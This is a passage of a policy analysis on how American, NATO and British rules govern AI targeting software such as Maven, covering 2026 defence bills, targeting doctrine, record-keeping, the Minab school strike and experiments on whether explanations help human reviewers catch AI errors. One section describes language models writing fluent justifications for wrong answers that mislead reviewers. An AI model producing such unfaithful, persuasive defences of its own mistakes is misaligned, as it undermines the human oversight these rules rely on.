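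The House version directly addresses whether the rules cover software like Maven, but it leaves the answer to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association describes it as sparer than the Senate's version and more deferential to the department. The Pentagon could comply by extending the existing explainability and interface requirements to targeting software, or by writing separate, lighter rules for planning tools.

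On 8 June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a more detailed proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). It would write into law a review process for any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability". The term "artificial intelligence capability" looks broad enough to cover Maven, but the bill does not define it, though it does define artificial intelligence by reference to an earlier law.

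It also has an exceptions clause that repeats the directive's exclusion of "systems that are not weapon systems". There are two ways to read this:

- The exception removes all software that is not a weapon. Maven is out, and the words "artificial intelligence capability" add little beyond AI that is already inside weapons.
- The exception removes nothing. The clause opens by describing its contents as categories of autonomous weapon systems, and a system that is not a weapon cannot belong to such a category. Maven stays in.

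The second reading fits the rest of the Coons-Reed bill better. The bill puts AI capabilities in a higher risk level if they use personal data protected by privacy law or health regulations, and it requires a privacy assessment for them. These provisions would rarely apply if the bill covered only weapons. But one heading refers to "supporting" AI capabilities, and the bill would have reviewers check that a capability completes "engagements" as its commander intended, which suggests that the drafters had weapons in mind. Coons and Reed's own summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes a framework for "AI-enabled autonomous weapon systems". A court or a Pentagon lawyer could find support for either reading unless the bill added a one-sentence definition.

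The risk levels also fit targeting software poorly. A weapon is in the higher level if its failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life. An AI capability is in that level if it uses protected data or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the capability's mission. A detector that mislabels one farm vehicle in a thousand might do its overall job very well by that standard, which does not include the risk to the people in the vehicle.

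The bill improves on the directive by naming analysts. Before development starts, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would have to verify that the design allows "commanders, operators, and analysts" to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That would include the people who first accept or reject Maven's detections. But the review before fielding mentions only commanders and operators, so the Under Secretary would have no explicit duty to check that the finished system worked for analysts.

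The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill on 10 June. It largely follows Coons-Reed, and the Republican majority accepted the language into its base text, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee also added large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision is meant to keep people in authority over lethal force.

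The resulting text would require systems to let "commanders and operators" exercise ultimate human responsibility, a phrase that again leaves out analysts. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A wrong nomination that an analyst caught in time would fit in that repository, if the software was in scope. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, summarises the Senate bill's rules as applying to "autonomy and AI in weapons", which is closer to the narrow reading.

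None of this was law in early December. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page final version of the defence bill on 8 December, and that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. The Senate instead wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961, so some version will probably pass.

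It is less clear what happened to the provisions on targeting software. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, have no section heading that refers to Directive 3000.09 or to AI in target selection. That is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the provisions, because Congress put last year's waiver notice and AI assessment framework much later in the bill, in sections 1061 and 1533. The June texts show what each committee wanted but are a poor guide to what the negotiators agreed to.

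### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

While Congress debated which software the rules should cover, the Pentagon revised its guidance on how forces choose targets. According to Bloomberg, the joint targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (quoted in Wondrasek, 2026). Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* contrasts these with today's "human in the loop" systems. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint doctrine has changed. The Air Force carried 50 revised definitions from it into its own targeting doctrine, along with new requirements on reducing harm to civilians.

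The quoted wording does not go as far as Wondrasek's conclusion that the change "ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger". An "action" could be firing a weapon, but it could also be pointing a camera at a suspicious vehicle or opening a target folder. The phrase also describes a kind of system that the doctrine anticipates, but does not give permission to use one.

Monitoring would still be a large change for a reviewer. If a system needs approval, a nomination that nobody has reviewed waits, whereas if a person only monitors the system, it goes ahead. Suppose the earlier hypothetical system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time for only 600. If the errors are spread evenly, the other 400 nominations include about 40 wrong ones. Under monitoring, the system acts on all 40, and a better explanation on the screen makes no difference because nobody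 has read it.

The change could also bring targeting software under the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers systems that select and engage targets without further operator input. If Maven started an artillery strike by itself and a person could only interrupt it, the software and the guns together would meet that definition. The person's ability to interrupt the strike would not exempt the system, because the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

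The Department of Defense also makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover without specific approval. A command that wanted to connect Maven to its guns in this way would therefore need senior approval or a waiver, if the department considered the connected parts a single weapon system. If the AI's actions stopped short of force, Maven would probably remain outside the directive, even though its analysts could no longer hold back a nomination just by not approving it.

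## Requirements for traceability, and what records do for reviewers

The Pentagon and NATO each have a principle of traceability. Britain has no principle by that name, but JSP 936 imposes several duties to trace and record. Tracing an output fully would mean following it back to the data, model version, design choices and people behind it. A reviewer deciding on one nomination needs only a small part of that information, and the texts cover that part least.

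### Three kinds of record

People use the word "traceability" for three different kinds of record:

- Build documentation describes how developers made a model, including its training data, design choices, tests and known weaknesses.
- An operating log records what a system did in use: which outputs it gave, when, from which model version, and what people did with them.
- An evidence link connects one nomination to the images, reports and database entries behind it, ideally with their dates.

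Suppose a system nominates a building as a naval headquarters. The build documentation might show that developers trained the detector on pictures from two satellites. The operating log might show that version 3.2 nominated the building at 04:12 and that an analyst accepted it at 04:13. The evidence link might show that the nomination is based on a 2013 photograph and a database entry that nobody has checked since. Only the evidence link gives the analyst a reason to reject the nomination.

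The log can't help the analyst make that decision because its most important entry, the decision itself, is recorded afterward. The build documentation is available beforehand, but it describes how the model behaves across thousands of images, and an analyst with about a minute per nomination will not read it.

Build documentation and logged verdicts can still help reviewers indirectly. Trainers can use the documentation to teach analysts where a detector tends to fail, and developers can use the verdicts to improve the model, as they do with Maven. These uses improve later nominations or make analysts warier in general, but reviewers still wouldn't learn from them that the photograph behind this particular nomination is 13 years old.

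### What the American, NATO and British texts require

The American principle commits the Department of Defense to developing and deploying AI so that relevant personnel "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes ...". The department says this includes having "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

Most of that list is build documentation. "Data sources" could mean the images used to train the model or the live feeds it searches. If it means the live feeds, an analyst might have a claim to know which image a nomination came from. Training images are the more likely meaning, since methodologies, design procedures and documentation all belong to development. "Auditable" also suggests an inspection done without time pressure. The principle does not mention individual outputs or logs.

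Directive 3000.09 goes a little further for weapons. Designers must make a weapon's technology and data "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense also requires its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to set standards for the data that programmes collect after a weapon enters service, which is a step towards an operating log.

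NATO combines traceability and explainability in a single principle. In November 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could specify which records a member must keep.

JSP 936 is much more detailed. It starts with how engineers trace conventional software. They break each requirement for the whole system into high-level software requirements (what the software should do) and then low-level ones (how it will do it), and link those to the code and the tests. The links run both ways, so an engineer can find the code that meets a requirement or the requirement behind a piece of code.

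The UK Ministry of Defence admits that in AI, particularly machine learning, developers often lose the tracing of requirements at the low-level stage. If the requirement is to recognise missile launchers under snow, a conventional programmer can point to the lines of code meant to do it. A trained model has no such lines, because the ability comes from a very large number of values that training adjusted together. The ministry concludes that it is difficult to make sure the software meets its requirements, and that this raises the risk of using it.

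As a remedy, it says developers should document and trace a requirement in the usual way where they can still break it down. Where the model has to learn the behaviour, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. This is a reasonable substitute, but it changes what developers can prove from a record. They can show that a model trained this way usually finds launchers under snow, but they can't trace one wrong label back to a faulty step.

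JSP 936 also requires teams to assure and record the provenance of data (where it came from and what happened to it) "from the point of collection to ingestion by the AI". This requirement appears among the rules on preparing data for machine learning, so it probably covers training and test data. Even if it also covered live imagery, the required record would end when the data enters the model, and the clause doesn't require teams to link the data to the resulting nomination.

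Other provisions are more directly relevant to the reviewer. Products made with AI, such as documents and images, must carry a clear statement that AI was used. For high-risk products, information on how developers built and checked the AI should also be available, but to the "risk owner", who may be several levels above the analyst. Where AI gives "advice" to an operator, the team should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance. This is the closest the document comes to an evidence link, but it is only a "should", and its stated purpose is to show how much the AI influences the operator. A team could do this once, in a design study, without putting anything on the screen.

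JSP 936 requires teams to monitor a system's performance in use, which will usually involve keeping some data, but it does not expressly require them to log individual outputs.

| Text | Build documentation | Operating log | Evidence link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traceable principle | Required | Not mentioned | Only on a generous reading of "data sources" |
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | Required | Standards for data collected in service | Arguable |
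| JSP 936 | Required in detail | Monitoring required, but no express duty to log outputs | Alternative sources recommended |

There is a good argument for emphasising build documentation. It is the easiest of the three to write into a contract, and without it a ministry can't investigate, repair or replace a model it bought from someone else. An evidence link can also be hard to supply when a system has fused dozens of feeds, some of which the analyst isn't cleared to see. Still, a programme could comply with all three texts while giving its reviewers only a box and a label.

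### The Senate's duty to keep records

The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require systems to log target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's summary. It had not become law by early December. The text drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which is more explicit about the purpose of the records. Kelly's bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic and the actions of human operators, in enough detail "to enable post-engagement review".

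The duty to keep records therefore supports later investigation, but its scope is narrow. Under the Kelly bill, the records only have to be good enough to check compliance with the bill's own policy, which is mainly that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate human responsibility and that the department follows ethical and legal principles. An investigator could establish from such records that an operator had the power to stop a strike and did not use it, yet might not learn whether the photograph used to identify the target was out of date. All the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

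A neighbouring clause does concern the moment of decision, and would require a system to give operators enough information about its status and decision logic to understand and control it. This would help an operator notice that a data feed had failed, but the information would describe the machine rather than the target.

Records made afterwards could still be useful if they let the department count errors. The Kelly bill would require reports to the incident repository to include cases where an AI capability selected a target inconsistent with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, whether or not anyone attacked the target. The department could then calculate a wrong-nomination rejection rate, the share of these errors that were caught.

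The result would probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors, though. In the earlier hypothetical, reviewers reject 30 of 100 wrong nominations and approve 70. If investigators later discover only 10 of those 70, the repository holds 30 caught errors and 10 missed ones, and the rejection rate appears to be 75% when it is really 30%. To correct for this, the department would have to recheck a random sample of approved nominations, which the bill does not require.

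The companion U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed would slightly weaken the older traceable principle. It requires AI that "promotes an appropriate understanding" of the technology, development processes and operational methods. This closely follows the first half of the principle, but the bill does not require relevant personnel to "possess" that understanding, and it omits the second half, which covers auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

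The committee's full bill may partly make up for that. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs" and another on a "functional bill of materials" for AI. A bill of materials lists components, so it would be build documentation. The first heading suggests a rule that outputs should include their sources. If the section does require that and covers targeting software, it would be the only American requirement to show reviewers a link to the evidence.

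In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs proposed a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets before a strike using a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

### How much an evidence link could help

An evidence link helps only if reviewers open it and can recognise a mistake when they do. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on whether they open it.

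Suppose the same hypothetical reviewers, who reject 30% of wrong nominations without opening the evidence, would reject 80% of those whose evidence they opened, and that they choose which to open roughly at random. If they open one in ten, the overall rejection rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%, or 35%. If they open half, it is 55%. But if the link also reassures reviewers who don't open it, so that they reject only 25% of those wrong nominations, the overall rate with one in ten opened is 30.5%, and almost all of the benefit is lost.

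Reviewers have time to open only a limited number of evidence links. At the earlier pace of 72 seconds per nomination, spending a minute on the evidence would leave 12 seconds for everything else. Requiring evidence links therefore helps a unit much more if it slows down its reviews or displays the one crucial fact, such as the date of the image, without a click.

### The strike on the school in Minab

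On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children, and other counts put the death toll higher.

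The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, noted that by 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

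Reports also broadly agree that the American intelligence was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes two central failures: people missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and intelligence systems did not exchange information. An official told KEYT, a California broadcaster, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

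Accounts of AI's role in the Iranian school strike conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to a common kind of human mistake. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with old imagery and staffing cuts, according to the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target.

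These accounts are compatible: people may have failed to update a record, Maven may have recommended the site because of that record, and reviewers may have accepted the recommendation too quickly. But AI may have played a smaller part. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven also matched targets in Iran with the units best placed to strike them and drafted courses of action. If people had put the school on a target list years earlier and Maven only planned the attack, AI did not nominate the school as a target.

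The public can't yet tell which of these happened. Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, according to KEYT, but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still relied on the available evidence to assess the strike's legality. A few specific records would settle most of the dispute over AI.

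| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven nominate the site, or did people list it earlier? | Log entry for the site's first appearance, with its origin and any model version |
| What did the nomination rest on? | Evidence link with image dates and the last review of the database entry |
| Could Maven read the analyst's note? | List of the databases connected to it on the day |
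| What did reviewers see? | Saved copy of the screen, including any warnings |
| What did reviewers do? | Log of the items they opened, the time they took and the warnings they overrode |

Build documentation would probably settle little, because the public accounts point to old information rather than a detector misreading a picture. Logs of the kind in the Kelly bill would let investigators, but no one else, answer the first and last questions, and perhaps the second.

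An evidence link might have saved the school, depending on what it showed. A link to an old photograph would have supported the wrong nomination, because it would have shown a building inside a military compound. Semafor similarly argues that without comparing current images to older ones, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison, and the 2018 joint targeting manual made vetting by the intelligence agencies optional. The date of the photograph, the analyst's note or a recent image beside the old one would each have given a reviewer a reason to stop.

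PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the story, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is right, the system did warn that its intelligence was outdated, and the failure was in letting people proceed without resolving the warning.

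Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could be good at this because it can easily find every target whose latest image is more than a year old, which is tedious for people. But it would need access to the databases that hold notes like the one about Minab, or it would confirm the old record from the same sources.

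## Requirements for explainability, and what explanations do for reviewers

An evidence link shows a reviewer which images and records a nomination is based on, while an explanation shows why the system made a nomination from that material. American, NATO and British policies all address explainability or understanding. Most of the wording concerns how well people understand a system in general, and only the British texts mention individual outputs.

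### Who has to understand, and what

The most specific American wording is in paragraph 1.2.a(2)(c) of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon's technology and data to be transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre points out that this clause was new in 2023. He links it to the spread of deep learning, a way of training large neural networks, since 2012, because the resulting systems are often hard to interpret.

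The clause requires the technology to be transparent *to* personnel but explainable *by* them. Read literally, it has people do the explaining, which could affect what a reviewer sees. An engineer who could tell an investigator how a detector works would satisfy the clause, even if the detector never displayed a reason for any of its outputs.

The origin of the wording supports the literal reading. According to Scharre, the clause tracks the Pentagon's AI ethical principles. The traceable principle contains "transparent", "auditable", "data sources" and "relevant personnel", but not "explainable". It instead requires that personnel "possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology. The directive's drafters seem to have condensed this existing requirement about what staff know, and probably did not mean to add a requirement about what machines display.

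The clause covers "technologies and data sources", not individual nominations, which counts against a more demanding reading. That reading is possible because a weapon's operator is surely among the relevant personnel, and operators of some weapons could explain the technology only if it displayed its reasons.

NATO's principle of explainability and traceability is less specific about the audience, committing members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" without saying to whom. It lists review methods, sources and procedures as means of achieving this, along with verification, assessment and validation by NATO or its members. Testers and certifiers do most of that work, usually long before an operator sees a target. NATO's 2024 revision of the strategy adds nothing to this wording but includes plans for more testing facilities and assessment templates.

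The British principle of understanding is broader. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and that designers must build in the means of understanding them. It said staff might need to know the strengths and limits of AI in general, the purpose of a particular system, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it might fail. All of this would help an analyst, but it describes the system rather than any individual output.

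JSP 936 repeats the principle word for word and develops it in paragraphs 59 to 65. The UK Ministry of Defence describes understanding as the product of both transparency and explainability. Project teams must identify the groups that interact with the AI or its development and work out how much each needs to understand. These groups may range from designers and operators to civilians and allied forces, and explanations should suit each one. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full visibility, the team should find another way to give people enough understanding. This could be very important for a detector whose supplier refuses to reveal how it works.

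Two later paragraphs deal more directly with what the reviewer sees on screen. Paragraph 123 recommends interfaces that "enable the user to understand system behaviour". Paragraph 167 recommends that models include "appropriate explanations of their output", along with measures of uncertainty. Both use "should", so neither is compulsory.

| Text | Who must understand | What | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
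| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | "Relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources | As appropriate to the harm an unintended engagement could do |
| NATO principle | Nobody named | AI applications | "Appropriately" |
| British principle of understanding | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | "Appropriately" |
| JSP 936, paragraphs 61 to 63 | Each group the team identifies | The system or its development | Well enough to use or develop it responsibly |
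| JSP 936, paragraph 167 | Each group, perhaps through different views | Outputs and their uncertainty | Through "appropriate" explanations (recommended only) |

An analyst who knows how developers trained a launcher detector, where it tends to fail and when not to use it could satisfy most of the requirements in the table, even if the detector displays only a box and a label.

### Paragraph 60 and the reliance on tests

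Paragraph 60 of JSP 936 weakens the British commitment to understanding outputs. The ministry notes that the difficulty of explanation depends on the system and its use. It adds that even if designers and operators understand very well how a machine-learning system is built and trained, and how its learned parameters lead to decisions, it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain in human terms how the system reached an individual decision.

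The ministry responds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing, evaluation, verification and validation are therefore "critically important". People may be unable to explain any individual operation, but they can know a system's overall risk and performance. The ministry argues that this knowledge lets them judge whether the system is effective and safe and whether its benefits justify its risks.

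In paragraph 207, the ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate a certain number of wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and warns that refusing to allow for this could waste the benefits of AI. Under paragraph 208, a team may be able to argue that its AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. However, the ministry prohibits adopting an AI system when the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

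The 2022 policy had already moved in this direction. The ministry acknowledged that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully because of their "black box" nature. It instead required that people be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" thoroughly enough to satisfy the formally accountable officials. Under this wording, a team can audit the system without auditing individual outputs.

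This is compatible with the principle that people must understand outputs, but only in a modest sense of "understand". An analyst might understand the label "towed gun" by knowing what it means and how often such labels are right, without knowing why the model applied it to a particular shape.

The ministry has good reasons for its position. A detector's output comes from a vast number of small calculations, and any explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of them. Similarly, an experienced analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance but struggle to say how, and commanders judge such analysts largely by their record.

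Insisting on explainable models could also do harm if those models were less accurate. Suppose a force replaces a detector that gets 5% of its nominations wrong with an explainable one that gets 10% wrong. If reviewers rejected 30% of the old detector's wrong nominations, they approved 35 wrong targets in every 1,000 nominations. The new detector's explanations would have to raise that rejection rate to 65% just to keep the number at 35, and higher still to make people on the ground safer.

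But a reviewer has to decide about one nomination at a time, and test results only describe the system as a whole. If tests show that 10% of nominations are wrong, the reviewer knows that a batch of 1,000 contains about 100 mistakes but not which ones they are. A reviewer who becomes more cautious in response will reject more correct nominations along with more wrong ones, because the average doesn't help tell them apart. The law of war also requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians in each attack, not just on average.

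More detailed test results would help. JSP 936 requires testing across the whole operating domain, so a team might learn that its detector does badly in snow. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 nominations come from clear weather and include 40 mistakes, while 200 come from snow and include 60. A reviewer who rejected every snowy nomination would reject 60% of the wrong nominations, but also 140 correct ones, or about 16% of the correct total. That is far better than tossing a coin. To do better still, the reviewer needs information that distinguishes one snowy image from another.

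So the reasoning in paragraph 60 is a sound basis for deciding whether to field a system, but not for deciding whether to accept a nomination. Its defenders could reply that reviewers need a second look at the target more than an account of the model's reasoning. Experiments on explanations give this some support.

### Kinds of explanation

Explanations of a single output come in several forms. If a detector nominates a missile launcher, the reviewer might see:

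- a highlight over the part of the image that most influenced the model;
- the evidence for the second most likely label, such as "lorry", beside the evidence for "launcher";
- the training images that most influenced the answer;
- a written reason, such as "long vehicle with a raised rail";
- a worked solution that sets out each step from the data to the answer.

A highlight is usually an estimate of the model's reasoning, though it can look like a direct view of it. LIME, a widely used method, repeatedly hides different parts of the input, records how the model's answer changes and fits a much simpler model to the results. The highlight marks the parts that matter most in the simpler model, which may not match the original model.

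### Explanations that increased agreement

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several examples. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood its reasons.

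Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

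Everyone who had AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned more for correct answers, and those judging reviews learned after each one whether they were right.

The explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% of the time when the display also highlighted the words that supported the recommendation. People without any AI help were right 82% of the time.

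These totals hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the recommendation was right and lowered it when the recommendation was wrong. In targeting terms, reviewers would wrongly reject fewer correct nominations and also catch fewer mistakes. (A review had only two possible answers, so accuracy on the AI's mistakes is the same thing as the rejection rate. The logic questions had four, so a person could reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong answer.)

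On book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved participants' results by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, so this gain amounts to less than half a review per person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second-choice answer whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain items, as intended, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they suspected a mistake but couldn't work out the right answer. A targeting reviewer has an advantage here, because they can reject a wrong nomination without knowing what the object is.

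Participants liked some explanations that did little to improve their accuracy. In one version, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people were not significantly more accurate with these than with the computer's own highlights. Of those judging beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. A programme office that selected its display by questionnaire would probably have chosen the hand-picked phrases.

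### Explanations that made checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose whether to check a machine's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. A simple version of the idea is that a person checks when

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, *v* is what catching a mistake is worth to them, and *c* is the effort of checking. An explanation can encourage checking by lowering *c*.

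Many explanations in earlier experiments barely reduced the effort of checking the AI's answer. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains the estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the meal from scratch, so people may well accept the answer without doing either.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument on 731 online workers in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line on the maze from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

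The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Adding the line reduced overreliance only for the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too. The lack of a benefit there suggests that an explanation has to save people a lot of effort to reduce overreliance.

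Accuracy on the largest mazes also rose, according to an exploratory analysis, which limits how much the false rejection rate can have grown. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, accuracy could rise only if any increase in false rejections was less than a quarter as large, in percentage points, as the improvement on the AI's mistakes. A commander could probably accept that trade-off.

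The later studies varied the explanation and the reward. Some participants got written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line and had to trace the route themselves. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. Overreliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers. The same reasoning implies a problem for targeting, because reviewers have less reason to check a detector's output as the detector improves and *p* falls.

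The maze explanations were unusually good, however, because the researchers designed them so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A highlight over a lorry that the model has mistaken for a launcher has no such flaw. It might mark the long flat bed, which many launchers also have, and give the reviewer a plausible reason for the wrong answer.

### What the pooled evidence adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a targeting reviewer does. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

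Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on how to divide a task between people and machines.

Explanations may still have effects that this result hides. On Bansal's beer reviews, the gains from explanations when the AI's recommendation was right and the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out, so an analysis of overall performance would show almost no effect. Averaging could also hide a benefit limited to tasks like the largest mazes. The experiments also varied greatly, and there were too few to detect whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others.

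The 2024 analysis did find that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study that used the same interface for different tasks, people classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If they are right, a reviewer's skill at reading imagery may matter more than the explanation on the screen.

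Newer evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and pool 420 papers on how people work with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The advantage was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002).

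But this advantage is relative to people working alone. The 2026 analysis found that AI did much better than people on decision tasks, so an explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would also have increased the advantage. The analysis did not separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also call their search for such patterns exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Their result is equally compatible with explanations raising or lowering the rate at which people reject wrong outputs.

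### Explanations written by language models

Generative AI makes this uncertainty more serious because a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. That reason is another output of the model and may not describe the calculations that produced the answer. This already matters for targeting, because an unnamed official has described conversational systems that rank lists of potential targets for people to review.

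An older study by Bansal tested explanations on logic questions. The researchers shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at a similar length. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants who saw an explanation read a competent argument for it, and they did worse on those questions than participants who saw only a confidence score. People wrote these arguments, but a language model that defends its own mistakes would put a reviewer in much the same position.

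The maze studies give another reason for caution. Written directions were harder to check than a line drawn on the maze, because readers had to match each word to a place. An analyst reading a paragraph about a satellite image similarly has to match the words to places in the image, and may have about a minute for the whole nomination.

In paragraph 37 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. The ministry does not apply this warning to explanations, although a written explanation from generative AI is also an output and can be just as credible and wrong.

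Written explanations could still help if they pointed to something the reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer could check "The rail is down in the 08:15 image and raised in the 09:40 image" in a few seconds if both images were attached. "The vehicle's shape and position are consistent with a launcher" offers a reason to agree but nothing specific to check. The average in the 2026 analysis may well include both kinds of explanation.

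### Whether any policy asks for explanations that reviewers can check

The experiments suggest that an explanation helps people reject wrong outputs when it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. The reviewer must also be able to recognise the mistake in the explanation, as with the wall in the mazes. This is only a working rule, because it rests heavily on one set of maze studies with online workers, and neither those workers nor Bansal's were analysing surveillance imagery.

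Even a checkable explanation of a detector's output would not reveal some of the worst mistakes. It can help a reviewer see that a supposed launcher is a lorry, but not that a correctly identified building, like the one in Minab, is now a school. To catch that kind of error, the reviewer needs to check whether the target is lawful, which usually requires evidence the detector never used.

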